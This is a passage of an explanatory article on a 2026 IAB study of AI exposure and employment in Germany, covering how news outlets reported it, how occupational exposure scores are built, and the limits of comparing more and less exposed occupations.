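# The October 2026 IAB study of AI and employment in Germany

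## What the study found and how it was reported

On 13 October 2026 the Institute for Employment Research (IAB) in Nuremberg published a study of how employment in Germany had changed since artificial intelligence (AI) began to spread through working life. It found no general fall in employment in the occupations where AI can do most. Since 2022 full-time employment in those occupations had developed better than in occupations where AI can do less. The exception was workers aged 20 to 29, whose employment fell somewhat more in the occupations where AI can do most. This link with AI was weak enough to be due to chance, though it had grown stronger over time. The researchers attributed the decline among young workers mainly to Germany's weak economy.

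Such studies are mostly prompted by concern about generative AI, which produces text, images, computer code or other content on request. It came into wide use after the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the year in which the IAB's comparison starts. Earlier automation mainly took over physical and strictly repetitive work. Generative AI can draft a letter, summarise a file or write software, so it also affects office work, including the simpler tasks that employers often give to beginners.

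### The institute and its study

The IAB is the research institute of the Federal Employment Agency, the public body that pays unemployment benefit in Germany and helps people find work. Its economists also advise policymakers. The German Council of Economic Experts, which assesses the economy for the federal government, consulted the IAB while preparing its annual report. *Zur Entwicklung des deutschen Arbeitsmarkts, der Arbeitskräfteallokation und den Auswirkungen der KI* (2026), which the IAB wrote in response, covers the German labour market and the effects of AI on it. It was written for a hearing on 8 September 2026, five weeks before the October study came out. IAB's *All publications on the topic "Arbeitsmarkt und künstliche Intelligenz"* lists 26 authors for the paper, including all three who wrote the October study.

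Melanie Arntz, the institute's vice-director, and the researchers Michele Dinelli and Oliver Schlenker published the study, *KI als Jobkiller für Berufseinsteiger?* (2026), as an article of about eleven minutes' reading in IAB-Forum, the institute's online magazine. The title translates as "AI as a job killer for people starting their careers?", and in the subtitle they answer with an "all-clear with a reservation" (*Entwarnung mit Vorbehalt*). The same morning the institute put out a press release, *KI bisher kein Jobkiller, aber Berufseinsteiger zunehmend betroffen* (IAB, 2026), with the main figures and a comment from each author. Most of the public learned of the study through that release or news reports that drew on it.

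The figures cover full-time workers aged 20 to 64 from 2022 to 2025. Excluding part-time work slightly affects what the figures mean, because an employee who cuts her hours to part-time is no longer counted even though she still has her job, and new part-time jobs are not counted either.

The researchers compared occupations by their AI exposure, the degree to which AI could do or speed up the tasks that make up an occupation. A high score means that the technology is suited to the work, not that employers in that occupation have bought it or that it has replaced anyone. The IAB's German term, *KI-Betroffenheit* (literally "the state of being affected by AI"), is easy to misread as a measure of actual effects, because in everyday German a person who is *betroffen* has already been hurt or otherwise affected. The press release uses the word in both senses. Its text calls occupations *KI-betroffen*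 because of what AI could do in them, but its headline describes career entrants as *zunehmend betroffen* (increasingly affected), referring to something that is happening to them.

### Full-time employment by age

The IAB gave its main results in percentage points, the unit for the difference between two percentages. If employment grows by 7 per cent in one group of occupations and by 1 per cent in another, growth in the first group is 6 percentage points higher (not 6 per cent higher, since it is seven times as large). The employment gap is the difference in employment growth between more exposed and less exposed occupations. It is positive when employment grew more in the more exposed occupations.

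IAB found that full-time employment among workers aged 20 to 29 fell by 1.2 percentage points more in highly exposed occupations than in less exposed ones. Among older workers, the gap favoured the more exposed occupations, by almost 6 points for those aged 30 to 39 and about 5 points for those aged 40 to 64.

A gap of this kind shows how two groups of occupations moved relative to each other, but not how either moved on its own. A six-point gap could mean that one group grew by 7 per cent and the other by 1, or that one grew by 2 per cent and the other shrank by 4. For the youngest group, the IAB reported a fall that was 1.2 points greater in highly exposed occupations, which implies that employment fell in both groups. For example, if each group had 100,000 full-time workers in their twenties in 2022 and the less exposed group had lost 2,000 of them by 2025, the highly exposed group would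 have lost 3,200. These numbers are hypothetical, but the difference of 1,200 workers corresponds to the 1.2 points the IAB reported.

The 1.2-point gap for workers in their twenties is small on its own, but it lies about 7 points below the gap for workers in their thirties. Compared with other occupations, the exposed ones gained workers over 30 and lost workers under 30. Whatever made these occupations do comparatively well after 2022 did not extend to their youngest full-time staff. AI is one possible cause of this split, but there are others. The split is a stronger reason to keep studying young workers than the 1.2-point gap alone.

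Workers also move between the age groups as they get older. Someone who was 28 in 2022 was 31 in 2025 and had moved from the first group into the second. The number of workers in their twenties can therefore shrink without any dismissals, if fewer people start work than turn 30. The IAB's figures by age compare what economists call stocks, the number of people employed at a given date, rather than flows, the hirings and departures that change that number. The "career entrants" in the IAB's headline are part of a flow, and they overlap only partly with the young workers in the study. A 29-year-old who finished an apprenticeship at 20 counts as a young worker but has been in the occupation for nine years. A shortage of first jobs would affect the number of workers in their twenties, but the effect would be diluted and delayed.

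IAB described the link between higher AI exposure and employment at ages 20 to 29 as slightly negative, not statistically significant, and growing stronger over time. A result is statistically significant when it would be unlikely to arise by chance if there were no true link. There may be no link here, or one too small or too recent for the data to separate from noise, so the result does not prove that AI has had no effect on young workers. The growth over time is some evidence of an effect, since the effect of a spreading technology should grow in its early years, but another trend over the same period could produce the same pattern.

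The authors' comments stay within these limits. Schlenker named the weak economy as the main reason for falling employment among the young and thought AI had probably played "a rather subordinate role". Arntz said that higher exposure does not necessarily go with weaker employment, and that AI should stay under observation beyond 2025 because the field is moving so fast. The institute went further in only one place. The two-sentence summary on the page of Arntz and colleagues describes an increasingly negative *effect* (*Effekt*) among younger people, while the press release uses the word *link* (*Zusammenhang*). "Effect" implies that AI caused the change, but the figures by age establish only a link, meaning that two things moved together.

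### The reports of the day

The study went online at about 9:15 a.m., and the press release followed at 9:56. Its headline, in English, was "AI so far no job killer, but career entrants increasingly affected". Over the day, news desks differed in which of these two findings they emphasized.

Deutsche Presse-Agentur (dpa), the news agency that supplies most German newspapers, ran its report with a headline saying that AI was not yet making employment shrink. The report appeared at 10:36 as Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Studie: KI lässt Beschäftigung noch nicht schrumpfen*. It opened by saying that many people fear for their jobs, but that labour market data do not currently support this fear. Regional papers run such reports unchanged. Rhein-Zeitung's *Studie* (2026), published at the other end of western Germany, had the same headline and opening, so dpa's choices about what to include affected readers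 of both papers.

Two other agencies reported both the reassuring and the troubling findings. For *IAB: KI bisher kein Jobkiller* (2026), Dow Jones used the institute's own headline but described career entrants as "affected" instead of "increasingly" affected. In *KI ist in Deutschland bislang kein Jobkiller*, pressetext put the reassuring finding in the headline and the troubling one in the line below. It also wrote that the growing *use* of AI in German companies had not led to a massive slump in jobs. The IAB had compared occupations by exposure, not use, and had ruled out a "general" slump, which is not quite the same as a massive one.

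By the afternoon the emphasis had reversed. At 14:26 the news channel ntv published *Studie liefert Hinweise auf erschwerten Berufseinstieg durch KI* (2026) ("Study provides indications that AI is making entry into work harder"), under the tag "Warning sign for younger people". Six minutes later RTL published *Berufseinstieg erschwert* (2026), with the blunter statement that AI "hits young people in Germany". Both broadcasters used dpa's opening lines with one addition: the data do not yet bear out the fear of losing one's job to AI, "at least for most age groups". This implies that the data do bear it out for the remaining age group, but the IAB found no statistically significant link in that group. The study does not support RTL's headline, which leaves no room for doubt, while ntv's is more careful because it refers only to "indications".

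The IAB found that employment in exposed occupations had held up well compared with employment elsewhere. In its headline, dpa turned this into a causal claim, that AI had so far cost no jobs worth mentioning in Germany. Schlenker's "subordinate role" comes close to that claim, but he was speaking of young workers and said only that it was probable. The phrase "at the moment" also overstates how current the evidence is, because the October 2026 report relies on figures that end in 2025.

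The body of the dpa report takes about a minute to read, and the agency names the press release as its source. The three figures by age are correct, and the omissions all concern young people. The report told Ostfriesen-Zeitung readers that the link was negative for people under 30 and that their employment had fallen by 1.2 points more in exposed occupations. It did not mention that the link was statistically insignificant, that it was growing, or that the IAB considered the weak economy the main reason why young people's employment was falling at all. With the economy left out, AI is the only explanation given for the one bad figure in the report. The article was meant to calm readers, but it left them with a firmer impression of harm to the young than the institute had given.

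The last paragraph of the dpa text also misstates a finding. The IAB had described a "possible" warning sign in two areas, manufacturing and non-academic occupations (those that do not typically require a university degree), where higher exposure went together with falling employment at ages 20 to 29. In dpa's version, the researchers see dangers from AI "in industry, above all in non-academic occupations", which makes the second area part of the first. This obscures the fact that the finding also covers many occupations that have little to do with factories, such as office clerks, sales staff and medical assistants. Dinelli had emphasised the finding on non-academic occupations in the press release because the public debate was about young graduates and his results pointed to a different group.

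In the same paragraph, the agency reports that employment among young people is developing badly above all where the influence of AI "is already high". This wording presents exposure, a rating of what AI could do, as an effect it has already had. The IAB's press release also refers in its first sentence to occupations "with high AI influence" (*mit hohem KI-Einfluss*), before switching to *KI-Betroffenheit*. A journalist with forty minutes to write had little reason to suspect that either term referred to a score.

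## How occupations are rated for AI exposure

Researchers usually rate an occupation's exposure to AI by breaking it into tasks, judging whether AI could speed up each one, and averaging the judgements. In a comparison like the IAB's, this average determines which workers count as highly exposed, so the employment gaps can be no more informative than the rating.

### From a list of tasks to a score

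Many later studies borrow their rating from Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2024), whose paper *GPTs are GPTs* came partly from researchers at OpenAI. It concerns large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar chatbots, which take in text and produce text. Eloundou and colleagues started from O*NET, a database in which the US Department of Labor lists the tasks of American occupations, about 19,000 in all. Human raters, and separately the language model GPT-4, put each task into one of these categories:

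- E0, no exposure: a language model would save little or no time, or the quality of the work would suffer.
- E1, direct exposure: a language model on its own could at least halve the time the task takes, with no loss of quality.
- E2, exposure through added software: the model alone could not halve the time, but a program built around it could, for example one that looks up a firm's records and passes them to the model.

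The test is fairly demanding, because under the original rule a task counts as exposed only if AI saves at least 50 per cent of the time it takes. A task that takes 20 per cent less time with AI counts as unexposed. KOF (2026), the economic research institute of ETH Zurich, uses the score in a study of the Swiss labour market and gives the same threshold. *Jeder vierte Betrieb nutzt mittlerweile generative KI* (Friedrich and Kagerl, 2026), an IAB brief on AI in German workplaces, describes the test more loosely, as whether a language model could do the task faster or help noticeably without loss of quality.

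An E1 task earns one point, an E2 task half a point and an E0 task nothing. If every task has the same weight, the occupation's score, which Eloundou and colleagues call β (beta), is

β = (number of E1 tasks + 0.5 × number of E2 tasks) ÷ number of all tasks

It runs from 0 to 1. The table works it out for a payroll clerk, with tasks and ratings invented for illustration.

| Task of a payroll clerk (invented) | Rating | Points |
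|---|---|---|
| Answer written questions about payslips | E1 | 1 |
| Draft letters to health insurers and tax offices | E1 | 1 |
| Keep track of changes in tax and insurance rules | E2 | 0.5 |
| Enter new starters and leavers in the payroll system | E2 | 0.5 |
| Check time sheets against contracts | E2 | 0.5 |
| Run the monthly calculation of gross and net pay | E0 | 0 |
| Settle a disputed deduction face to face | E0 | 0 |
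| Authorise the payments | E0 | 0 |

The points add up to 3.5 over eight tasks, so β is about 0.44. The half point for E2 is a convention. Eloundou and colleagues also calculate one version that gives E2 tasks no points, which would put this clerk at 0.25, and another that gives them a full point each, which would put the clerk at 0.63. Choosing between the versions means guessing how much of the added software companies will build.

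The ratings also date from 2023, when the raters' instructions described a model that could process about 2,000 words at a time and had no information about recent events. Language models have since surpassed both limits, so many tasks that the raters put in E2 or E0 might now belong in E1. A comparison between groups of occupations needs only their order, which would be unchanged if all scores had risen by the same amount. But progress has been uneven across tasks, and the old ratings don't show how far the order has shifted.

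Counting tasks also ignores how much time workers spend on each. The invented clerk may spend a few minutes a week on letters and several days a month on time sheets, yet the letters get twice as many points. The human raters knew language models better than they knew most of the occupations, a limitation that Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge.

### Carrying the score over to Germany

German employment records use the official German classification, the *Klassifikation der Berufe 2010* (KldB 2010), so researchers have to match its occupations to the American ones, usually through an international classification. The match is seldom one to one. A German tax clerk (*Steuerfachangestellte*) may run payrolls, keep books and prepare tax returns, which the American list divides among three occupations. If those three had scores of 0.44, 0.60 and 0.55 (again invented), a simple average would give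 the German tax clerk 0.53. Using this average means assuming that she divides her time equally among the three jobs and does each as an American would.

Broad occupation groups make the score even less precise, because a single figure for a group such as "IT occupations" can hide very wide differences within it. A related IAB measure, from the online tool Job-Futuromat, gives the share of an occupation's tasks that machines could do. Using this tool, IBE, a research institute in Ludwigshafen, found a share of 36 per cent for heads of IT and 86 per cent for IT systems electronics technicians (IBE 2025).

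Finally, researchers divide the occupations into groups. Some cut the list in half, while others form fifths and compare the top fifth with the rest or with the bottom fifth. Suppose half the occupations score above 0.40 and a fifth score above 0.55. The tax clerk, who scores 0.53, counts as highly exposed under the first rule but not the second. A narrow top group contains the occupations where an effect should be largest, but it has fewer workers, so its figures vary more by chance. Bagnoli (2026), who compares the United States and Europe, finds that sorting by fifths hides large differences between occupations, and that employment moves differently at different levels of seniority within the same occupation.

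### The measure behind the October figures

In its press release on the October study, the IAB contrasts "high" with "less" exposure but names neither the measure nor the cut-off. "Less" could cover every occupation below the top group or only those at the lower end. The 1.2-point gap among workers in their twenties might well change with a different cut-off, but the release doesn't include enough information to tell by how much.

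The most likely candidate for the study's measure is the score of Eloundou and colleagues, which Friedrich and Kagerl had used at the IAB five months earlier under the same name, *KI-Betroffenheit*. But the IAB has more than one measure. The lecture *Auswirkungen Künstlicher Intelligenz auf Arbeit und Arbeitsmärkte der Zukunft* (Stops, 2025) presented IAB results based on patents. The economist Michael Webb developed that method in 2020. It compares descriptions of tasks with descriptions of what patented technologies do, and the score is higher the closer the two are in content. It treats AI as technology that learns from experience to make predictions, which includes much more than chatbots.

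The IAB writes in its press release that non-academic occupations are on average less exposed than academic ones, which narrows down the possible measures a little. This fits both a language-model score and a patent-based one, since Stops reports that AI applications tend to target highly qualified work. It makes an older measure of what machines can take over less likely, because less qualified jobs have traditionally scored higher on it.

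The choice between a language-model score and a patent score would affect how to read the possible warning sign that the IAB found among young workers in manufacturing. On a language-model score, the exposed employees of a car-parts maker are mostly office staff such as buyers, bookkeepers and export clerks. On a patent score, people who inspect parts or monitor machines could also count as exposed. Falling employment among the office staff would point towards generative AI, while a fall among inspectors and machine monitors might have more to do with robots, cameras or a shortage of orders.

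### What machines could take over, and what they are used for

The older measure is the IAB's substitution potential (*Substituierbarkeitspotenzial*), the share of an occupation's tasks that computers or computer-controlled machines could already do. It covers all digital technology, from welding robots to accounting software, and measures whether technology could take over a task, not whether it would save time. In the payroll table, the two measures differ on calculating net pay. Ordinary software has done this for decades, so the task adds to the clerk's substitution potential, but it adds nothing to β because a language model would not speed it up. Drafting a letter is closer to the opposite case, because the model halves the time but a person may still have to check the letter and take responsibility for it.

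Even a high substitution potential describes only what technology can do. *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsmarkt* (2026), a survey of the evidence by the Halle Institute for Economic Research (IWH), cites a study of Saxony-Anhalt by Kropp and colleagues, who found that a rise in what machines could technically do did not automatically come with job losses. A machine may cost more than the worker, or demand for the work may grow as its price falls.

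Complementarity is the extent to which AI makes a worker more productive instead of unnecessary. IWH takes the idea from Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), economists at the International Monetary Fund, who argued that high exposure alone does not determine what happens to a job. Workers in highly exposed jobs are more likely to gain from AI if complementarity is high, and more likely to be replaced if it is low. They estimated complementarity from job features such as responsibility for other people, the consequences of a mistake, face-to-face contact and the length of training. They reasoned that society will not soon let a machine pass sentence in court, even if it drafts judgments well. Complementarity is therefore also a prediction, and it depends on laws and customs that can change.

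Observed use is a different kind of evidence because it records what people do with AI at work. Researchers divide it into automating use, in which the program does the task, and assisting use, in which a person does the task with its help. Nurski (2025) notes in *Is AI Leaving Young Workers Behind* that the employment declines in an American payroll study were concentrated where AI automates tasks.

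The German data come from DiWaBe 2.0, a survey of employees by four research institutes, including the IAB and BIBB, the Federal Institute for Vocational Education and Training. It asks employees whether AI relieves them of tasks and whether it improves the quality of their work. BIBB averages the answers by occupation group, counting non-users as zero. A low average can therefore mean that few people in the group use AI, or that many use it but it relieves them of little. The survey also counts AI use broadly. According to Stops, most of the use it records is indirect, through AI built into office and communication software or into vehicles. A lorry driver can therefore count as an AI user but have almost no exposure on a language-model score.

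### A programmer, a payroll clerk and a doctor

Programmers score high on any measure of exposure to language models, because code is text, but the consequences are disputed. The Institute for Advanced Studies in Vienna (IHS, 2025) reports that experts in highly analytical jobs such as software development gained less from AI than those in advice or sales, because AI tends to replace some tasks in analytical jobs but complement the work in advice and sales. Programmers who lose tasks do not necessarily lose their jobs, since cheaper software may lead customers to order more of it. IWH found more people looking for work in software development and programming in 2025 than in 2023, above all among the highly qualified. It could not say whether AI, other structural changes or the weak economy was responsible, and a high exposure score is compatible with all three.

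The measures rate the payroll clerk differently. Her invented β of 0.44 is middling, her substitution potential would be high because much of her work follows fixed rules, and her complementarity would probably be low. The kind of AI also matters. Kiel Institute's *AI is transforming job profiles* (2026) links language and speech-recognition AI with higher employment across the board, but image-recognition and translation AI with lower employment in clerical and administrative occupations. If a scanner that reads receipts and sick notes threatens the clerk's job, a language-model score may miss it. Her boss may fare better, since IHS counts experts in finance and accounting among those who gain most, while workers in routine and auxiliary jobs suffer slight losses. A coarse occupation code would give the clerk and her boss the same score.

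Doctors write many referral letters, discharge reports and notes, and this work is exposed to AI, while examining patients and operating are not. Complementarity is high because the doctor is responsible for the diagnosis even when AI drafts the report. Friedrich and Kagerl see considerable potential for AI in medical documentation and in first advice to patients, yet health care was among the sectors where few workplaces had adopted generative AI by 2025. They point to unsettled liability when a chatbot gives wrong advice.

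### One score for opposite effects

These cases lead to the most serious objection to exposure scores, which is that they group workers whom AI helps with workers whom it replaces. Suppose that the highly exposed group consists of two occupations of equal size, and that AI raises employment by 5 per cent in one and lowers it by 5 per cent in the other. Total employment in the group would not change, and a researcher who looked only at the average would wrongly conclude that AI had no effect on employment.

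German data show something similar. *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) studied earnings and job stability from 2017 to 2023 and found no meaningful effect of AI on average, but notable differences by skill. Storm works at IHS, so the IHS figures are not independent confirmation. The study measures how strongly local employers ask for AI skills in job advertisements, rather than using a task score, and most of its period predates ChatGPT. It therefore shows that an average can hide opposite effects, but not that generative AI has had such effects since 2022.

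Hall and Santiago-Vela (2025), in *Arbeiten mit Künstlicher Intelligenz*, warn against the "exposure fallacy" of concluding from a high exposure score that a job is in danger. They cite Winters and Latner, who say that automation both replaces experts and augments expertise. The fact that exposed occupations are doing well on average also doesn't show that AI threatens nobody in them.

The October study partly addresses the objection by analysing age groups, manufacturing and non-academic occupations separately. The gap changes sign with age, but age is a crude stand-in for complementarity. A 27-year-old doctor and a 27-year-old payroll clerk are in the same age group, and if AI helped one and displaced the other, the figure for workers in their twenties would still combine the two effects. Sorting occupations by complementarity as well as exposure would be a more direct test, but it would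 require a second set of judgements.

Researchers can fix exposure scores before the outcomes are known. Raters who worked from American task lists in 2023 did not know how many clerks or programmers Germany would employ in 2025, so their judgements could not depend on those numbers. Employment conditions can, however, affect measures of observed AI use. A firm that cannot find bookkeepers may buy AI to fill the gap, and a firm in trouble may buy it while cutting staff for other reasons. AI use would then appear alongside labour shortages in the first case and dismissals in the second, though it caused neither. With a fixed score, researchers compare everyone whose work AI could have changed with everyone else, whether or not their employers adopted it. Medical researchers do something similar when they count all patients who were offered a drug, including those who never took it. Using a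 fixed score makes the comparison less distorted by employers' reasons for adopting AI, but if few employers adopted it, the measured effect will be small even if AI greatly changes the jobs where it is used.

Even when the scores are fixed, a researcher still chooses which score and cut-off to use. Trying several of each and reporting only the most striking result would lose much of the advantage of fixed scores. Publishing the result under more than one measure helps address this problem, even when the first measure is reasonable.

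### How well the scores predict use

Exposure scores are useful for studying AI's effects only if they are related to where AI spreads. Friedrich and Kagerl conducted the best German test of this so far, using the IAB's annual survey of about 15,000 workplaces. Between July and early November 2025, employers were asked whether they used generative AI. Workplaces with a larger share of staff in exposed occupations used it significantly more often. The comparison held constant workplace size, age, industry, federal state and share of highly qualified staff, among other things, so industry differences, such as banks using more AI than building firms, do not fully explain the result. Friedrich and Kagerl measured the make-up of the workforce in mid-2022, before ChatGPT came out, so that AI could not already have changed it.

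The test has limits that matter for the October study, because employers gave one answer for the whole workplace and the survey did not ask how many employees used AI. A brewery whose marketing department writes advertisements with a chatbot counts as a user even if nobody in its accounts office uses AI. The result shows that exposed staff and AI tend to be found in the same workplaces, but not that the exposed staff use it. Friedrich and Kagerl treat the result as an association, since something they could not measure, such as good management, may affect both AI use and other features of a workplace.

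Employers also do not know about all of their employees' AI use. Mauer (2026) reports in *Künstliche Intelligenz am Arbeitsplatz* that a large part of AI use among German employees is informal and not built into company processes, so workplace surveys undercount it. Informality also weakens the link from AI use to employment. A clerk who polishes her letters with a chatbot without telling her employer can go home earlier or answer more letters, but the employer has no reason to plan for fewer clerks until the time she saves shows up in the firm's figures. An exposure score may therefore be a fairly good predictor of who tries AI but a poor predictor of whose job had changed by 2025.

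## What a comparison between occupations can show

In its press release, the IAB reported how employment had developed in exposed occupations. The summary on the page of Arntz and colleagues makes a larger claim, that new data show no general fall in employment *due to* AI (*durch KI*), and so does the dpa headline in Ostfriesen-Zeitung. Getting there from the employment gap takes four premises:

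1. If AI were cutting jobs, the cuts would appear first in highly exposed occupations.
2. Without AI, employment in more and less exposed occupations would have grown at the same rate.
3. AI has left the less exposed occupations untouched.
4. The employment that the researchers count includes the jobs at risk.

None of these has to hold exactly. An error of one point would hardly matter to the gap of almost 6 points among workers in their thirties, but it could account for most of the 1.2-point gap among workers in their twenties.

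### One gap, different totals

A gap between groups of occupations does not, on its own, show how total employment changed. The table gives two invented outcomes for 2025, assuming that each group had 100,000 full-time workers in 2022.

| | Highly exposed | Less exposed | Employment gap | Both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One group grows, the other shrinks | 103,000 (+3%) | 97,000 (−3%) | 6 points | 200,000 (0%) |
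| Both groups shrink | 99,000 (−1%) | 93,000 (−7%) | 6 points | 192,000 (−4%) |

In both rows the exposed occupations are 6 points ahead, but in the second row 8,000 jobs have gone.

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) gives a real example from American payroll records. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three fifths. Despite this gap of 21 points, total employment in the age group fell by only 1.9 per cent. The exposed occupations had employed about 57 per cent of the group, so their decline lowered the total by about 6 points, while growth in the others added a little over 4. Workers of this age made up less than a tenth of the sample, and employment across all ages grew by about 6 per cent.

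Calculating a total from the gap between groups therefore requires knowing the size of each group. Atkinson and Yamco (2026) did this for the United States in *Young Workers' Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*. They found that exposure was associated with falling employment only among younger workers, and inferred that AI had so far affected the overall unemployment rate only slightly.

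For workers over 30, the IAB's release gave the gaps but not the growth rates behind them. It said that "employment growth" was higher in the exposed occupations, which suggests but does not establish that employment there grew. The ifo Institute, an economic research institute in Munich, compared 140 occupations in *Frühindikator zeigt starke Wirkung von KI auf Berufschancen von Einsteigern* (2026) and found that employment of young entrants is falling in highly exposed occupations while total employment is stable. The number of older workers in those occupations must therefore have held steady or grown. The two institutes may define "highly exposed" differently, but the ifo finding makes a general decline among older workers in these occupations unlikely.

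### Where job cuts would appear first

Generative AI can replace only work that it can do, so it seems almost true by definition that its job cuts would begin in exposed occupations. It is harder to say when those cuts would become visible, because an employer who needs fewer people usually starts by not filling vacancies, which lowers headcount only after somebody has left. IWH, using figures from the Federal Employment Agency, reports that registered vacancies fell more in knowledge, technical and creative occupations in 2025 than in other occupations. A weak economy also reduces vacancies, so this is not evidence of AI's influence by itself.

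In the American payroll data, almost all of the change among young workers came from hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers left their jobs less often after 2022, and that this drop was at least as large in highly exposed occupations as elsewhere. If German employers behave similarly, a hiring freeze could last for years before the number of workers aged 40 to 64 fell behind, because few people of that age are new to their occupation. German dismissal law would lengthen the delay because it makes laying off established staff slow and expensive.

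The premise is more plausible for mass dismissals, the kind of change that "job killer" suggests. If employers had used AI to dismiss large numbers of established staff by 2025, most of those people would have worked in occupations with high scores, and the employment figures would have shown it. A gradual change through hiring would show first among the young, so a favourable figure for older workers is weak evidence against it. The group's average could also hide losses in a few occupations.

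### Parallel trends

To measure AI's effect on employment, a researcher needs an estimate of the counterfactual, which is what employment would have been without AI. Difference-in-differences bases this estimate on a comparison group. The researcher subtracts the change over time in the comparison group from the change in the exposed group. Suppose that employment rose from 100,000 to 104,000 in exposed occupations and fell from 100,000 to 98,000 in less exposed ones. The changes are +4 and −2 per cent, so the difference is 6 percentage points. The method assumes that employment in the exposed occupations would also have fallen by 2 per cent without AI, so it attributes all 6 points to AI.

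Lasting differences between the groups, such as higher pay in one of them, drop out of this calculation because only changes enter it. Different rates of growth don't drop out. The method therefore works only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without AI, an assumption that economists call parallel trends. Its role is easier to see when the gap is split into parts:

gap = (growth of exposed occupations without AI − growth of less exposed occupations without AI) + (effect of AI on exposed occupations − effect of AI on less exposed occupations)

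Under parallel trends, the first bracket is zero. If AI has had no effect on the less exposed occupations, the last term is zero too. The gap equals AI's effect on the exposed occupations only when both are zero. The IAB's gaps are differences of this kind, but in its press release the institute treats them as links, not as estimates of what AI caused.

Researchers usually test parallel trends by looking at the years before the technology arrived. The IAB's release starts in 2022 and gives no earlier trend, so that evidence has to come from other studies. *New Technologies and Jobs in Europe* (Albanesi, Dias da Silva and colleagues, 2024) covers 16 European countries, including Germany, from 2011 to 2019. Occupations more exposed to the AI of that time, such as image recognition and machine translation, increased their share of employment, so they grew faster than average. The link also tended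 to be positive within individual countries, and the share of these occupations declined in only very few.

Their estimates give a rough idea of how large a gap was normal. When jobs were ranked by exposure on a scale of 100, a job 25 places higher increased its share of employment by about 2.6 per cent more on one measure of exposure and 4.3 per cent more on another. If the scale is split in the middle, the two halves are 50 places apart on average, so the more exposed half would have outgrown the other by roughly 5 to 9 per cent in eight years, or 2 to 3 per cent in three. This conversion is crude because it uses an average over many countries and older measures of exposure, one of which ranks livestock farmers at the top. But it suggests that exposed occupations would have grown a few per cent more than the others between 2022 and 2025 even without ChatGPT. The earlier growth was confined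 to the most highly skilled third of jobs, so it may be part of the long expansion of graduate work.

A rising trend also affects how to read the figure for young workers. If exposed occupations would normally have gained 2 points among workers in their twenties, a gap of −1.2 points is a shortfall of 3.2 points. Albanesi and colleagues found the positive link particularly in occupations with many young workers, but they did not follow the young workers themselves.

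American evidence points the other way. The title of *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) states its finding for the United States, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who cite it, found uneven trends in their data. Among workers aged 22 to 25, the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, when the pandemic closed shops and restaurants. They had lost this lead by November 2022 and then fell about 17 points behind. A study that started in mid-2020 would have reported a 30-point drop, almost half of it a return to the pre-pandemic gap. No comparable series establishes the trend in exposed German occupations between 2019 and 2022, and a base year so soon after the pandemic could distort the German gaps too.

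Even if the trends were parallel up to 2022, they could have diverged afterwards because the weak economy affected some occupations more than others. *How Exposed Is the German Job Market to AI?*, a web article that cites the Federal Statistical Office, reports that manufacturing lost 143,000 jobs (1.8 per cent) in 2025 and construction lost 23,000 (0.9 per cent). Machine operators and bricklayers score low on measures of exposure to language models. When they lose their jobs, employment in the less exposed group falls relative to the more exposed group, even if AI has no effect.

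Brynjolfsson and colleagues also use older workers as a placebo group, reasoning that most differences between exposed occupations and others, apart from AI's effect on beginners, should affect experienced staff too. In the United States, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths was close to zero for ages 35 to 40 and statistically insignificant for the older groups, which supports the comparison for the young. In Germany, the gaps for older workers are 5 to 6 points. Either AI raised employment among these workers, or something else caused the gaps. If something else did, it probably affected workers in their twenties too.

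Researchers can reply by comparing more similar jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared occupations within the same firm, so that a firm's loss of orders could not produce the gap by itself. The estimates for young workers were still negative, though their precision varied. They also compared occupations with similar shares of graduates, which cut the estimated decline at ages 22 to 25 from 18 points to 9. It is hard to say which figure is better. The smaller one is closer to the truth if graduates had a difficult few years for other reasons, but if AI mainly replaces what people learn at university, the adjustment removes part of the effect the researchers want to measure. The IAB made a similar, narrower comparison by looking at manufacturing separately, and found a negative link for young workers there.

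### Effects on less exposed occupations

AI can change employment in occupations whose tasks it cannot do. Albanesi and colleagues describe two channels: higher productivity in one industry gives its business customers cheaper inputs, and higher incomes lead people to spend more. Suppose a law firm handles more cases with AI and raises its staff's pay. They eat out more often, and the restaurant downstairs hires another cook. AI created the cook's job, but the comparison counts that job as growth in the less exposed group, which makes the exposed occupations look worse. If the firm lays off half its clerks instead, the restaurant may have to let a cook go, and the loss of the cook's job makes the exposed occupations look better.

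Workers displaced by AI can also affect employment in less exposed occupations. Suppose an exposed and a less exposed group of occupations each employ 100,000 people, and neither number would have changed without AI. If 2,000 clerks lose their jobs and find work as drivers and warehouse staff, exposed employment falls by 2 per cent and less exposed employment rises by 2 per cent. The gap is −4 percentage points, twice the loss in the exposed occupations, although total employment has not changed. If instead 4,000 clerks stay unemployed and cut their spending so much that 4,000 shop and restaurant workers in the less exposed group also lose their jobs, the gap is zero even though 8,000 jobs have been lost.

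Comparing regions can capture such effects, because the lawyer and the cook usually work in the same one. *Artificial Intelligence and Employment* (2023) did this for Europe between 2011 and 2018 and found that regions with more AI-exposed occupations had, on average, better employment as a result. Albanesi and colleagues cite the opposite result for the United States, where Bonfiglioli and colleagues (2023) compared local labour markets and found that AI reduced total employment. Firms had adopted AI mainly in services, but employment fell in manufacturing too, and low-skilled and production workers lost more than others. Many of these workers would count as less exposed on a language-model score. Albanesi and colleagues point out that the American finding is compatible with theirs, since exposed occupations can gain a larger share of employment while the total shrinks. They therefore say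 that their own analysis does not address total employment.

Both regional studies concern older kinds of AI, so they show that spillovers can be large but not that generative AI had produced any by 2025. The best defence of the premise is that spillovers had had little time to develop. IWH puts the share of German firms using generative AI in 2025 at 24 per cent, and AI affects other people's jobs only after it has changed costs, pay or employment in the firms that use it. To hide heavy losses among exposed workers over 30, AI would also have had to cause even heavier losses among less exposed workers of the same age. It is hard to see how it could have done so within three years, and the troubles of German industry are a more obvious reason for losses among the less exposed.

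### Jobs and changes outside the count

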